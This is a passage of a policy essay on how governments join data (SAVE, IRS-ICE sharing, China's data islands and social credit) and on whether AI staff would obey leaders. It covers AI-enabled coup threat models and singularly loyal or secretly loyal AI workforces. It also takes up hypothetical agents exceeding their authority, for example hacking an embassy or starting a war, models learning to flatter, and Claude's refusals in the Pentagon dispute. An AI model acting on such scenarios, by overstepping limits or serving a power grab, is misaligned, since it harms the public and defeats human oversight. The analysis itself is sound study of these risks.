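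The clearest case of agencies joining their records is SAVE, a system run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Congress ordered it in 1986 so that benefit offices could check immigrants' status. For almost forty years, offices looked up one person at a time, usually by an immigration number, and could seldom use SAVE to confirm the citizenship of anyone born in the United States. In March 2025, Trump told DHS and the Social Security Administration to help states check the citizenship of voters. The two agencies signed an agreement on 15 May and launched a new version of SAVE a week later.

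The D.C. Circuit's *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026) describes the exchange. A state election office uploads a list of voters with their names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. DHS sends the list to the SSA, which compares each entry with its file. The SSA reports whether the number, name and birth date match, and whether its file shows the person as a citizen, foreign-born or dead. If the state supplied only part of a Social Security number, the SSA gives DHS the whole number for DHS's records. DHS passes the main results to the state, which may have to ask a voter for proof of citizenship if SAVE could not confirm it.

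None of this required AI, and the agencies had it running less than two months after the president's order, so technology can't have been what kept the two files apart. They were joined in 2025 because a president wanted it and the agencies did not wait for the usual procedure. The agencies did not publish the notices required by the Privacy Act until the autumn, after opponents had sued. Sooknanan quotes internal DHS documents from that summer that described the new system as "not in compliance" with the act and warned of "shortfalls in data accuracy".

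Small error rates matter a lot in a search like this because very few registered voters are non-citizens. In an invented example, a state uploads 10 million voters, of whom 1,000 are not citizens and 300,000 are immigrants who have become citizens. If the records wrongly show 5% of those 300,000 as foreigners, the search flags 15,000 citizens along with the 1,000 non-citizens, and about 94% of the flags are wrong. Real searches have also flagged citizens. In Travis County, Texas, a quarter of the voters whom SAVE flagged had already proved their citizenship, according to testimony reported by The Washington Times (2026). Some citizens elsewhere lost their registrations because they didn't answer a letter.

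Joining files can also repair them. La Nación's *Sistema SAVE y migrantes* reports that the SSA used DHS data to complete about 25 million records that lacked full citizenship information, and added 17 million missing dates of death from its own and State Department files. SSA staff were still reviewing another 8.5 million records with wrong citizenship information. But once one agency has copied from another, a match between their records is weaker evidence that the information is correct. If the SSA copies a DHS mistake about someone, a later comparison of the two files will appear to confirm it.

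Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that states ran tens of millions of voter records through SAVE before Judge Sooknanan struck down the new version in June 2026. She found that it broke the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act. On 4 September the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend her ruling, partly because the government had raised its main arguments too late. Three weeks later the Supreme Court suspended it by six votes to three. The majority wrote that the challengers' claims "likely lack merit", according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. The suspension lasts until the appeals are over, so in late 2026 the government can use the system although the courts have not finally decided whether it is legal.

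The administration also wants to do more than answer states' questions. In 2026 Trump ordered DHS to create a list of citizens for each state and send it to that state. In August the Supreme Court let this work go ahead during the government's appeal (*Trump v. California*, 2026). The order doesn't show that complete or accurate lists exist.

### Taxes and state programmes

Tax records have stronger legal protection than most. In April 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to give addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the part of DHS that arrests and deports people, and the acting head of the IRS resigned within days. That summer ICE asked for the addresses of 1.28 million people, and the IRS returned 47,289 records, less than 4% of the number requested. MundoNow's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026) reports that ICE had written "unknown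 address" in some requests instead of supplying one, and that it named the same contact person in every case.

A judge stopped further transfers of tax records to ICE in November 2025. In February 2026 another judge barred ICE from using the records it already had. National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #479* (2026) notes that those records were on one employee's computer, and that the judge also found storing them there unlawful. On 8 September an appeals court upheld the first judge's order. ICE can still request tax data for particular criminal investigations if it follows the procedure Congress set.

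This exchange could have made the tax records less complete. Immigrants without legal status have long paid taxes because the IRS promised confidentiality, and the second judge put the revenue from non-citizens at tens of billions of dollars, according to FedScoop's *Federal judge blocks ICE from using IRS taxpayer data in enforcement* (2026). If people stop filing because they fear deportation, the government loses their taxes and no longer has their current addresses.

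The administration had more trouble with the states. In 2025 the Department of Agriculture asked every state for the names and Social Security numbers of people who receive food aid. More than half complied, but about twenty sued, and in October a judge barred the department from cutting off their money for refusing. The Department of Justice sued states that would not hand over their full voter lists, and in January 2026 a judge dismissed its case against California. Federal health officials had more success with Medicaid, the health insurance programme for poor people. In December 2025 a judge let them give immigration officers addresses and other basic details from the states that had sued, though not medical records. Trump can't replace governors the way he could replace the head of the SSA, and most of the states that refused had Democratic leaders with their own reasons to oppose him.

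The most ambitious project is also the hardest to assess. Reichmann's *SupCo greenlights national citizenship database ahead of midterms* describes a second DHS system, a "data lake" that holds tax, medical, employment and biometric data from several agencies. The groups that challenged SAVE dropped their claims about the data lake, as the State of Texas notes in its *Motion to Dismiss Amended Complaint* (2026), so the SAVE rulings don't settle whether it is legal. Little is public about who uses it or how well its records match.

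Even a single agency may find its own files hard to join. On 30 October 2026 the SSA announced a Client Data System to let its staff see a person's earnings, marriages, benefits and notes of phone calls in one place. The agency already kept all of these records, but in separate systems. *'Without the person's consent'* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 23 attorneys general objected to a clause that would let DHS request these records to find foreigners, but Uno TV's *Seguro Social crea una nueva base de datos* says the clause belongs to a different SSA file. Gibson's account seems more likely, since the attorneys general cite the clause by number in a letter about the new system.

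### Data islands in China

Chinese officials have complained about "information islands" or "data islands" for more than twenty years. In the 1990s the government began to build national computer networks for customs and taxes, and later for policing. Each ministry built its own network, running from Beijing down to the localities, and few connected to those of other ministries. In 2015 Premier Li Keqiang told a government meeting about a man who had named his mother as an emergency contact for a trip abroad. An office had asked him to prove that she was his mother. Another part of the state could have confirmed this from its files, but the man had to carry the proof between offices himself.

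The next year Li said that government departments held more than 80% of the country's data and kept most of it hidden. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued rules that made sharing the default. Departments had to classify their data as freely shared, shared on conditions or not shared. They largely made this choice themselves, so they could limit access to a file by attaching conditions to it.

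In *Big Data Dreams and Reality in Shenzhen* (2021), Jelena Große-Bley and Genia Kostka found that in Shenzhen, one of China's most technologically advanced cities, old habits of managing data and running offices were at least as great an obstacle as the technical problems. They also found a gradual centralisation in which lower levels of government risked becoming mere users of the city's platforms instead of controlling their own data. District officials who foresee this have good reason to be slow to share data.

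Officials also withhold records because they fear being blamed for leaks. In 2022 somebody offered for sale what appeared to be police records on a billion Chinese residents. An official who shares a file may have to answer for a leak in another office, and he can justify withholding it on security grounds. He would still have that excuse even if AI could convert the file in minutes.

In October 2023 China opened a National Data Administration to run data policy. It sits under the country's main planning agency and ranks half a step below the ministries whose files it is supposed to open up. This is a serious handicap because, as Lieberthal and Oksenberg found in the 1980s, even bodies of equal rank in the Chinese system can't give each other orders.

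The State Council then made stronger rules, which took effect in August 2025. A department may no longer obstruct sharing by inventing conditions. It has ten working days to answer a request for data it shares conditionally, and must give reasons if it refuses. Offices may not ask citizens for information they can get from another department. Higher-level bodies must also send data about a locality back to its government, because central ministries had been collecting records from local offices, which then could not access them.

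The 2025 rules repeat much of what the State Council ordered in 2016, which suggests that many departments had not obeyed. But sharing has improved in places. In 2016, Zhejiang province began a campaign to let people complete common official business in no more than one visit, which required its offices to exchange records. Any citizen could check whether this goal was being met, so a department that withheld its data was easy to notice.

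China struggled to join up local records even during the pandemic. In 2020, cities and provinces built phone apps that gave residents a green, yellow or red health code. The apps used different data and rules, and travellers found that one province would not accept another's green code. Beijing ordered the provinces to recognise each other's codes, but complaints went on for years. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou gave red codes to more than 1,300 customers of failing rural banks, some of whom were coming to protest. The codes had nothing to do with illness, and the officials apparently acted without any order from Beijing. After a public outcry, the city punished five officials.

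### The social credit system

China has no national score that rates each citizen on everything they do, although many foreign reports said it would after the State Council published a plan for a "social credit system" in 2014. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum has pointed out for years that these reports treated several separate schemes as one. The central bank keeps loan records, much as credit bureaus do elsewhere. Regulators rate companies, and courts publish a list of people who fail to pay what a judge has ordered. Some cities run their own points schemes. In Rongcheng, for example, residents started with 1,000 points and could gain some by volunteering or lose some for traffic offences. Vincent Brussee's book *Social Credit: The Warring States of China's Emerging Data Empire* (2023) is about these divisions.

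The courts' list shows that a state can do a lot while exchanging very few records. In 2016, 44 agencies agreed to act against the people on it, and by the end of 2018 the authorities had blocked about 17.5 million air ticket purchases. A ticket seller only needs to know whether a buyer's name and identity number are on the list. The agencies don't have to share tax returns or school reports, or agree on what makes a good citizen.

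Since late 2020 the central government has tried to limit the schemes. It told departments and cities to stop creating blacklists and penalties that had no legal basis, and it now publishes national lists of which records and punishments they may use. These rules reduce what local officials can do with social credit while giving the centre more control over it, so the state may be acting more as one in this area.

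### Whether an order from the top is enough

Trump got federal agencies to share records faster than Chinese leaders got many of their ministries to, even though the US is less centralised. One reason is that his demands were narrower. SAVE and the tax exchange both served the search for non-citizens, one of his main priorities, and he could replace officials who stood in the way. China's rules cover every department's data for every official purpose, so a department that delays has a good chance of being left alone.

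The two leaderships also met resistance from different groups. In the United States, the agencies gave way within months. After that, resistance came mostly from judges, state governments and private groups with lawyers, who stopped the tax exchange and held up SAVE for three months. Chinese departments have no independent court to turn to and can't openly defy the State Council, but for years they have delayed sharing data and attached conditions to it. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since the American record covers less than two years and China's leaders may never have made data sharing a top priority.

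Neither case shows that agencies can keep a particular file from a determined leader forever. Easier matching will probably make such leaders more dangerous, because once they have a file they can use it against far more people. The exchanges that work best, like SAVE and the Chinese courts' list, mostly pass on a few simple facts, such as whether someone is a citizen or has an unpaid debt. That is enough to keep someone off a plane or a voter roll. To direct people's work, schooling and family life, a government would need full records that many agencies kept accurate and consistent, and the orders in both countries have so far produced much less.

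## Whether AI staff would obey where officials do not

Trump obtained the Social Security records by changing who ran the agency. He didn't need most of its tens of thousands of employees, because a few staff with passwords could copy a file. Most government work takes many more people and goes on for years. A leader who wants to deport a million foreigners or run every school from the capital depends on officials who can slow the work down, talk to a journalist or refuse. The strong claim assumes that AI staff would do none of this.

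### Why rulers need other people

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Forethought argues that this need spreads power through society. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's report, says in the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that leaders who try to escape the limits on their power also need a justification their supporters can accept, which makes it hard to grab power openly.

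American officials have reasons to refuse an illegal order. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that the law protects employees from losing their jobs for refusing to break it, while a later president may prosecute those who obeyed. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, notes that officials also lack many of the president's legal protections. An illegal order can therefore be riskier for the official who carries it out than for the president who gave it.

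In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson resigned instead, and his deputy also refused. The next in line, Robert Bork, dismissed the prosecutor the same evening. Nixon needed only one willing official, so the refusals didn't stop him. But they caused a public outcry, and Nixon resigned within ten months.

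Officials can also expose actions they can't prevent. O'Keefe and colleagues note that the public learned from insiders about the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq and the surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed. They expect AI agents would not leak, because a government would have them built to keep its secrets. Officials might then give the agents their most controversial work.

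These checks are easy to overrate, because most officials carry out most orders, including bad ones. The Germans who "worked towards" Hitler often did more than he had asked. AI staff would probably affect obedience least in a regime whose officials already comply out of fear or ambition. They would make more difference in the United States, where, as Davidson says, soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect other soldiers to be too.

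### Replacing officials with software

Forethought argues that if advanced AI did the work of officials and soldiers, a leader would no longer need the people who might refuse orders. A leader has to earn and keep people's loyalty, but developers could train AI systems to obey one person from the start. Strikes would also put less pressure on the leader, because the work would continue.

In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI will take over work throughout the executive branch. The president demands that the systems put presidential directives first and only minimally check whether those directives are legal. The media protest and officials resign, but the president still replaces staff with loyal systems. The courts, under pressure from the president, allow it.

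The resignations help this president, who then has fewer people to dismiss. The scenario doesn't require a secret plot. A president could sincerely want a cheaper and faster government, and argue that the systems should follow presidential orders because the president lawfully heads the executive branch. Davidson thinks current American law might allow the military to program robot soldiers simply to obey the commander in chief. Forethought adds that a war or a pandemic could lead a government to install such systems in a hurry, with little scrutiny.

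The scenario only briefly covers the period in which people and AI work side by side. Human officials would have to buy, test and install the systems meant to replace them, and for months or years they could delay the project, leak its details or go to court. Some work would also stay with people for longer. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with the legal scholar Goldsmith, Rozenshtein conceded that AI is not yet good at controlling physical bodies and that judges will probably insist on hearing from a human lawyer.

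If the president did get such a workforce, the courts might struggle to keep up. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI agents could finish an illegal operation before a judge could forbid it, and victims would have to sue afterwards. Agents could also act online without revealing that they worked for the government, so nobody could prove who had hacked a rival politician, for example. An AI workforce might also be secretly loyal to someone other than the leader it appears to serve.

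### Dismissing people who resist

Presidents can already threaten officials with dismissal, and in 2026 the Supreme Court strengthened that threat. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, in March 2025. Congress had allowed presidents to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump's letters cited only his administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ruled six to three that this restriction was unconstitutional, overruling what remained of a 1935 decision that had protected independent agencies. The ruling puts similar protections at dozens of agencies in doubt, though the Court appears to have left room for an exception for the Federal Reserve.

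The commissioners were principal officers, the small group who run agencies and report only to the president. More than two million other people work for the executive branch, and most of them are legally protected from being fired without good cause. Bednar (2026), in *Slaughter's Silence*, argues that the ruling is best read as covering principal officers only. He worries, though, that the administration could claim it can fire anyone, because Chief Justice Roberts wrote of the president's power to remove "subordinates" and never mentioned the civil service.

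The administration had already made some career staff easier to dismiss. In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* created a category of "policy-influencing" jobs whose holders the government can dismiss at will. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* reports that agencies suggested about 50,000 jobs for the category, or 2% of the federal workforce. Trump issued a further order in June, and Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) asks a court to stop the scheme.

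The threat of dismissal seems to have frightened federal staff. In a recent survey that Bednar cites, 22.5% were confident that they could report a suspected violation of the law without retaliation. In a similar survey in 2024, 72% thought they could report one without fear of reprisal. The questions differed slightly, and people with complaints may have been more likely to answer the later survey, but the fall is very large.

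Frightened officials may obey more without telling the president what he needs to know. Bednar also argues that presidents achieve their aims mainly through agencies' capacity to do the work rather than through control over agency staff. At present, a president who fires half the factory inspectors gets fewer inspections. If software could do the inspections, he could fire the inspectors and lose very little. AI could therefore make the power to fire officials much more useful to a president, even if the courts never extended it.

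### The case for responsive staff

When officials slow-walk a president's orders, unelected staff are delaying the policies of someone voters chose. According to Ballotpedia, Roberts wrote that subordinates stay accountable to the president, and he to the people, only if he can remove them. The new rule on policy jobs has a similar rationale, and Holtzman Vogel's *New Federal Rule Removes Civil Service Protections for High-Ranking Career Employees* quotes the rule's aim of removing staff who "obstruct the democratic process by intentionally subverting Presidential directives". O'Keefe and colleagues, who worry about obedient AI, accept that helping a president carry out his policies would have significant benefits.

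Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein why one should talk of dictatorship if the president is elected and the law constrains the AI. Rozenshtein, who had already suggested that people imagine the same power in the hands of a president they oppose, replied that much depends on whether the law really would constrain the AI. He also described another view of democracy, in which the public's will is expressed through a balance between the president, Congress and the permanent staff.

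Goldsmith's argument is strong for lawful orders. An official who quietly drops a legal policy because she dislikes it is overriding an election. But Congress is elected too, and a president who ignores its laws is also overriding voters. The argument therefore supports staff who carry out the president's wishes faithfully only within the law. It also depends on voters being able to remove the president, so unelected rulers can't use it. If a president ordered his staff to interfere with the next election, their refusal would protect the accountability that Roberts wrote about.

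### A model of what the president wants

Rozenshtein expects something less dramatic than a fully automated government, and sooner. The White House would train a model, which he calls "TrumpGPT", on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, and keep updating it. Agencies would use it to check every memo, as well as meeting agendas and recommendations, against the president's priorities. A president can usually give serious attention to 20 or 30 issues. With the model, Rozenshtein says, the president could have an "opinion" on everything, including wetlands permits and rural broadband.

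In the interview with Goldsmith, Rozenshtein distinguished two ways of using such a model. Officials could still make decisions but have to clear them with the model first, or software could decide individual cases itself. He guesses that such cases, including benefit claims and import fees, make up 99% of what the executive branch does by volume. He thinks it would already be easy to build a system that scores every asylum application, which one president could set to refuse nearly everyone and the next to accept nearly everyone.

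If an AI model decides cases itself, it replaces the officials who might have resisted. If officials still decide but need the model's approval, they can describe a case in whatever way will get the answer they want, as Soviet ministries learned to do when presenting their plans to Gosplan. This would be harder if the model could also read their emails and files.

Rozenshtein's lecture cites a real case as evidence that such monitoring has begun, but the evidence is thin. In January 2025 an email headed "Fork in the Road" offered to let federal employees resign and keep their pay for some months. Rozenshtein says that DOGE used Llama 2, a language model made by Meta, to classify the replies. He adds that DOGE also used AI to assess whether employees' work was essential, based on their replies to a later email asking what they had accomplished that week.

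WIRED reported in May 2025 that DOGE staff had used Llama 2 on the replies to the first email. Employees accepted that offer by replying with the word "resign", so the software may have done little more than count them. NBC News had reported in February, citing unnamed sources, that the government planned to put the replies to the second email through an AI system, but this is evidence only of a plan. Rozenshtein, talking to Goldsmith, linked Llama 2 to the second email instead, but said, "I don't know how far they got." He is right that a similar program could search messages for signs of dissent, but there is no good evidence that DOGE measured anyone's loyalty this way.

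In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), an army lawyer, disagrees with Rozenshtein about where AI would most help a president. DiNapoli expects a president to gain more from a single model in the Oval Office than from copies of his opinions spread through the agencies. AI agents would each handle a subject, such as defence or the treasury, and send their findings to a central system that advised the president. Few rules would restrain its use, because most limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which a president need not follow. The Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches would still apply, and so might the law on keeping presidential records.

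A better-informed president would still need people to carry out orders. Even with perfect advice in October 1962, Kennedy could still have found that the Air Force had only a plan for a massive strike. DiNapoli's proposal would mainly help the centre know more and do little to make officials obey. He also recommends keeping the agents' data separate so that one agent's invented facts don't mislead the others, which would divide the president's private adviser into departments too.

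DiNapoli raises a legal question that matters more for Rozenshtein's version than for his own. The president can't delegate some acts, such as deciding whether to approve a bill. A court might well refuse to treat a model's prediction of the president's view as the president's decision.

### Vague orders and wrong guesses

Leaders lose control down a hierarchy partly because their orders leave out most of what staff need to know, and perfect obedience doesn't solve this. If a president orders his AI agents to clear the backlog of asylum cases quickly, they could comply by approving every case, refusing every case or deciding each one carelessly. Human officials sometimes sabotage a policy by following it to the letter, and software might do the same unintentionally.

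The agents could ask the president what he meant. But if they made a million decisions a day and asked about one in a thousand, the centre would have to answer 1,000 questions a day. The president would be as overloaded as Stalin was, so the agents have to guess what he meant.

An AI can guess wrongly what a leader wants because the leader has no definite preference. Goldsmith's example is an American attack in September 2025 on a boat off Venezuela that the US government said was smuggling drugs. The forces struck the boat a second time, and Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted the second strike. Goldsmith doubted that a model trained on Trump's preferences would have known what to do. Rozenshtein agreed that Trump's preferences are unstable, but thought he would have ordered the second strike if he could be sure of avoiding bad publicity. Training data may not settle what Trump wanted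 if even his own statement doesn't.

Rozenshtein's remedy is to show the president a sample of the model's decisions from time to time and correct the model. This would catch common mistakes but could easily miss rarer ones. If the president reviewed 1,000 decisions a year, a mistake that affected one decision in a thousand would have a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If the model made a million decisions a day, it would make that mistake about 1,000 times a day.

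Training the model to do what the president approves of could also make it more extreme. Hitler's officials made increasingly extreme proposals as they competed to please him. A model has no career to advance, but if its engineers reward it whenever the president is pleased, it may learn to exaggerate his known opinions, as chatbots learn to flatter their users.

Rozenshtein answers most of these objections by saying that the model only has to do better than people. Officials misread presidents too, and on most subjects they have little idea what the president thinks. This is convincing for routine matters such as the labelling of organic food. A model that is right more often than an indifferent official would give the president more control, even if it made many mistakes. Rozenshtein adds that making the executive even 10% more powerful would matter a great deal, a much more modest claim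 than the one in his lecture.

Goldsmith also suggested that a sensible president might not want his own opinions applied everywhere. The president might prefer the defence department's systems to learn from a defence secretary he had chosen for her expertise, and she might prefer some of them to learn from her specialists. Each step would improve the decisions but make them reflect the president's own views less.

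All of this assumes that the software follows its instructions. Goldsmith asked whether Rozenshtein was assuming away alignment problems, and Rozenshtein said he assumed only that AI systems would be better aligned than people. But software that fails less often than officials could still fail in worse ways.

AI staff might disobey by exceeding their authority, which a ruler may find more dangerous than a reluctant official doing less than ordered. For example, an agent ordered to find out who leaked a document might break into a foreign embassy's computers because that was the quickest way, and the ruler wouldn't know until the ambassador complained. An army of such agents could start a war without orders.

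Businesses also want agents that stay within their instructions, so developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent such failures and may succeed. If they fail, a government that replaced its staff with AI would not get the obedience that the strong claim assumes.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Software can also refuse because its maker built it to. This happened in a dispute between the US Department of Defense and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not let anyone use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that operate without human control.

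PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic argued that today's best models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved, and that mass surveillance with AI could threaten people's privacy. The Pentagon feared that Claude might fail commanders when they needed it. Claude had refused some government requests that involved threat assessments, classified documents or intercepted messages describing violence. Anthropic then developed a version called Claude Gov to handle more national security work, but kept its restrictions on autonomous attacks and mass surveillance. A disagreement over a sensitive military operation abroad increased the Pentagon's doubts.

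In February 2026 Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated the company a supply chain risk. The defence department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 26 March, as O'Keefe recounts, Judge Rita Lin in California granted the company a preliminary injunction, which temporarily restrained the government while the case continued. In August she ruled that the designation in her case was unlawful. The statute defines a supply chain risk narrowly, as an adversary that might sabotage or maliciously subvert government systems, and she found that the government had not justified treating Anthropic as one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that she also found the department had punished the company for criticising its views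 on AI.

The other case went to an appeals court in Washington, which ruled two to one for the department on 25 September. The statute in that case covers anyone who could deny or disrupt the working of the technology, whatever their motives. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also rejected the claim that the government had retaliated against the company for its opinions, saying that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing contract terms. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had read the word "manipulate" in the statute too broadly.

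Lin's ruling still stands because it concerns a different statute. The department can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it. The rest of the federal government may still use Claude under the appeals court's decision. Anthropic has said it disagrees with the decision and is considering further review.

In the dispute, software that the department had bought for its own use refused some requests, so AI staff are not automatically more compliant than people. But the department could get rid of the software. If 10,000 analysts refuse to help with surveillance, a government has to find 10,000 others and may have to fight each dismissal. It can replace a single model that does all 10,000 jobs by changing supplier, which is easier if it already buys from several.

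The two sides were arguing about lawful uses, so the court did not hold that the government may demand AI that breaks the law. Its reasoning could still cause trouble for companies whose systems refuse illegal orders. Katsas accepted the department's fear that Anthropic might stop Claude from doing things the department "deems contractually authorized and necessary". A government rarely admits that an order is illegal. If a company's system refused such an order, the department could deem the task authorised and call the refusal a risk to its supply chain. Another court might reject that argument, but suppliers will have to consider that it could succeed.

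Forethought recommends that developers write rules against helping with coups into their contracts with governments and into their systems' specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave. It adds that leaders can't remove such rules on their own if a developer enforces them technically. But the Anthropic case suggests that leaders can often avoid the rules by excluding the developer. They can also use a model that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama. Rozenshtein notes that Meta could not have refused to let DOGE use Llama, because DOGE did not need Meta's permission.

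Another weakness of developers' rules, even when they work, is that they let a company's executives decide what an elected government may do with its own tools. Many people who are glad that Anthropic refused to help with mass surveillance would object if another company refused to let the government use its models to enforce tax or environmental law.

### Software that refuses illegal orders

Law-following AI would use the law, instead of a company's judgement, to decide which orders to refuse. O'Keefe, who helped develop the idea, now stresses its limits. No legislature can foresee every situation, so the law will always have gaps. Clever AI systems will be good at finding them, and a law-following agent has no reason to refuse something the law permits.

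O'Keefe describes a system that could do great harm while obeying the law. It combines information that the government may lawfully hold, including purchased data, camera footage and mortgage applications. It looks for possible crimes, obtains warrants and recommends prosecutions. Such a system would probably find thousands of crimes that nobody had noticed. A malicious government could then use it to prosecute its opponents and spare its friends. Each prosecution might be sound, and defendants can seldom prove that the government singled them out.

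Rozenshtein observes that nobody is yet sure how to train a system to follow the law in general. It is also unclear whose reading of the law it should follow. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch on what the law allows, and O'Keefe and colleagues worry that presidents could use biased opinions from it to approve harmful uses of AI. If AI agents deferred to the president's lawyers, the president could change the agents' limits by replacing the lawyers. If they waited for the courts to rule, they might wait years. If they decided for themselves, software would be overruling an elected government on disputed questions, and Forethought doubts that people would trust military AI to do this. Forethought also warns that commanders could use AI to write justifications that persuaded the systems to support them.

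These difficulties are worst in borderline cases. Orders to shoot peaceful protesters or ignore a final court judgment are clear cases, and a system could learn to refuse them long before it could settle hard constitutional questions. Even refusing only these orders would rule out singular loyalty, provided that the leader could not retrain the system or buy another. Congress would probably have to require such refusals by law. Rozenshtein sees open constitutional questions about how far Congress may do so, and after *Slaughter* a president could argue that Congress may not force him to use subordinates who refuse his orders.

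### Approval by Congress

To fill the gaps in the law, O'Keefe himself proposes that Congress judge each system before the government uses it. Congress would first list "Protected Use Cases", areas where AI could threaten the constitutional order and courts could do little afterwards. He suggests including criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the use of the military at home. The law would forbid using an AI system in these areas unless Congress had approved it, with exemptions for testing and perhaps for narrow AI tools, which are unlikely to displace many officials.

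A president who wanted to use AI in a protected area would send Congress a detailed proposal describing the system, its safeguards and test results, who could operate it and for what purposes. Congress could demand changes, set an expiry date or require regular reports, and would then pass an ordinary law to permit that one use. Officials who deliberately used an unapproved system, and companies that deliberately helped them, could face civil and criminal penalties.

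The model for this is the Senate's power to confirm department heads. Senators examine a few top officials because they can't examine everyone. O'Keefe argues that if one AI system did most of a department's work, its design would matter at least as much as the choice of secretary. A hearing could also consider a system's general "character", meaning how it behaves in situations the rules don't cover. Senators are used to judging whether nominees have good character, which a statute can't define.

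O'Keefe admits that Congress is an unpromising body to trust with this. It is unpopular, deadlocked and short of technical staff, so he proposes a new office of experts with separate teams for each party. At present, the president can usually go ahead when Congress is deadlocked. Under O'Keefe's scheme, a ban would be the default, so the president would at least have to wait until Congress agreed. The government might then lose some useful systems, because members could block them for reasons unrelated to safety.

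The scheme would be weakest against the leaders it is most needed for. A president whose party firmly controlled both houses might win approval for almost anything. The president could also dismiss the federal prosecutors who enforce the criminal penalties, and pardon officials who broke the ban. Those officials would still risk civil penalties, and prosecution under a later president if they had not been pardoned.

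Congress would also have to pass the ban, and a president could veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Rozenshtein finds it very hard to imagine that many members backing any limit on presidential power while the parties are so divided. A president might sign such a law if he expected the other party to win the next election and did not want it to inherit an obedient AI workforce. He would be less likely to sign once he had such a workforce himself.

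## Whether copies of one system would act together

A government whose AI staff never refuse an order could still work against itself. If one agent is ordered to settle farmers in a valley and another is ordered to flood it for a reservoir, both can obey perfectly and ruin each other's work. People hope AI would prevent this mainly because software can be copied. Unlike human officials, a million AI agents could run on one model and share everything they learned.

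### A firm run by copies of its leader

The best-known account of how this might work is about companies. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay for his podcast, Dwarkesh Patel imagines a firm in which AI does every job at least as well as people do. He uses Google as his example. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has no time to oversee 200,000 employees himself, but Google could run as many copies of an AI Pichai as it had computers for. Patel would put one in each of the company's 30,000 middle-management posts. The copies would plan every product, review every code change and answer customers, all with the same judgement.

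The copies would also pool what they learned. A human firm loses much of what a salesperson knows about her customers when she leaves. Patel describes a central system, "mega-Sundar", that sends out specialised copies and later absorbs what they learn. The copies might pass this on in written summaries, in the numerical form that models use internally, or through direct changes to the central model. He expects almost no misunderstanding inside such a firm and no principal-agent problem, because every worker would pursue the company's profit. In Williamson's formula, nearly 100% of an order would survive each level, so even a very tall hierarchy would lose little.

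Patel puts only a 25% chance on such firms working roughly this way. He thinks a firm that plans everything internally can drift away from reality, so it needs the outside check of profits and losses. He also thinks the principal-agent problem would get worse at the very top, because the AI managers would know everything about the company while the shareholders would know no more than they do now.

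### From companies to ministries

Pooling lessons is hard in a ministry because it has no profit figure. If a copy of Pichai changes a price in Brazil and sales rise, the accounts show it, and mega-Sundar can teach the other copies to do the same. Suppose two copies run prisons in different provinces, and one spends its money on guards while the other spends it on teachers. It may take years to see which prisoners commit new crimes, and people disagree about how to weigh those crimes against escapes. The government could pick one number and reward the copies for improving it, but they might then improve the number without improving the prisons. Something similar happened in China's poverty campaign. If the government rewarded the copies for winning the leader's approval instead, they would learn to please the leader.

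Ministries also have duties that a chief executive's departments lack. Pichai can merge two divisions or close a product that gets in the way of another. In most democracies, a prime minister can't tell the environment agency to stop protecting rivers because the transport ministry wants a road. A statute requires the agency to protect them and often names the official who must decide. The two bodies may also have equal legal standing, so that neither can overrule the other. Copies with the prime minister's judgement, working in both bodies, would still have to apply different laws, and people living by the river could sue if the agency's copy didn't.

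A dictator can rewrite or ignore such laws, so in that respect he could run his ministries much more like Patel's Google. But he would face even less outside scrutiny than an elected government, which at least hears from voters and newspapers when something goes wrong in the prisons.

### The same model in two posts

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and on the text it receives. Copies have the same weights, but each gets its own instructions, reads its own files and reports to its own human superior. A copy instructed to prosecute a man will argue against a copy instructed to defend him. Even with identical instructions, two copies may answer differently, because most systems pick their words partly at random. Copies that keep notes on their work, or that engineers train further for a particular post, will grow less alike.

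Sergo Ordzhonikidze similarly changed sides when Stalin moved him from policing factory managers to running heavy industry. He was the same man with the same memories in both posts, so he was more like his earlier self than any two copies of a model with different files would be like each other.

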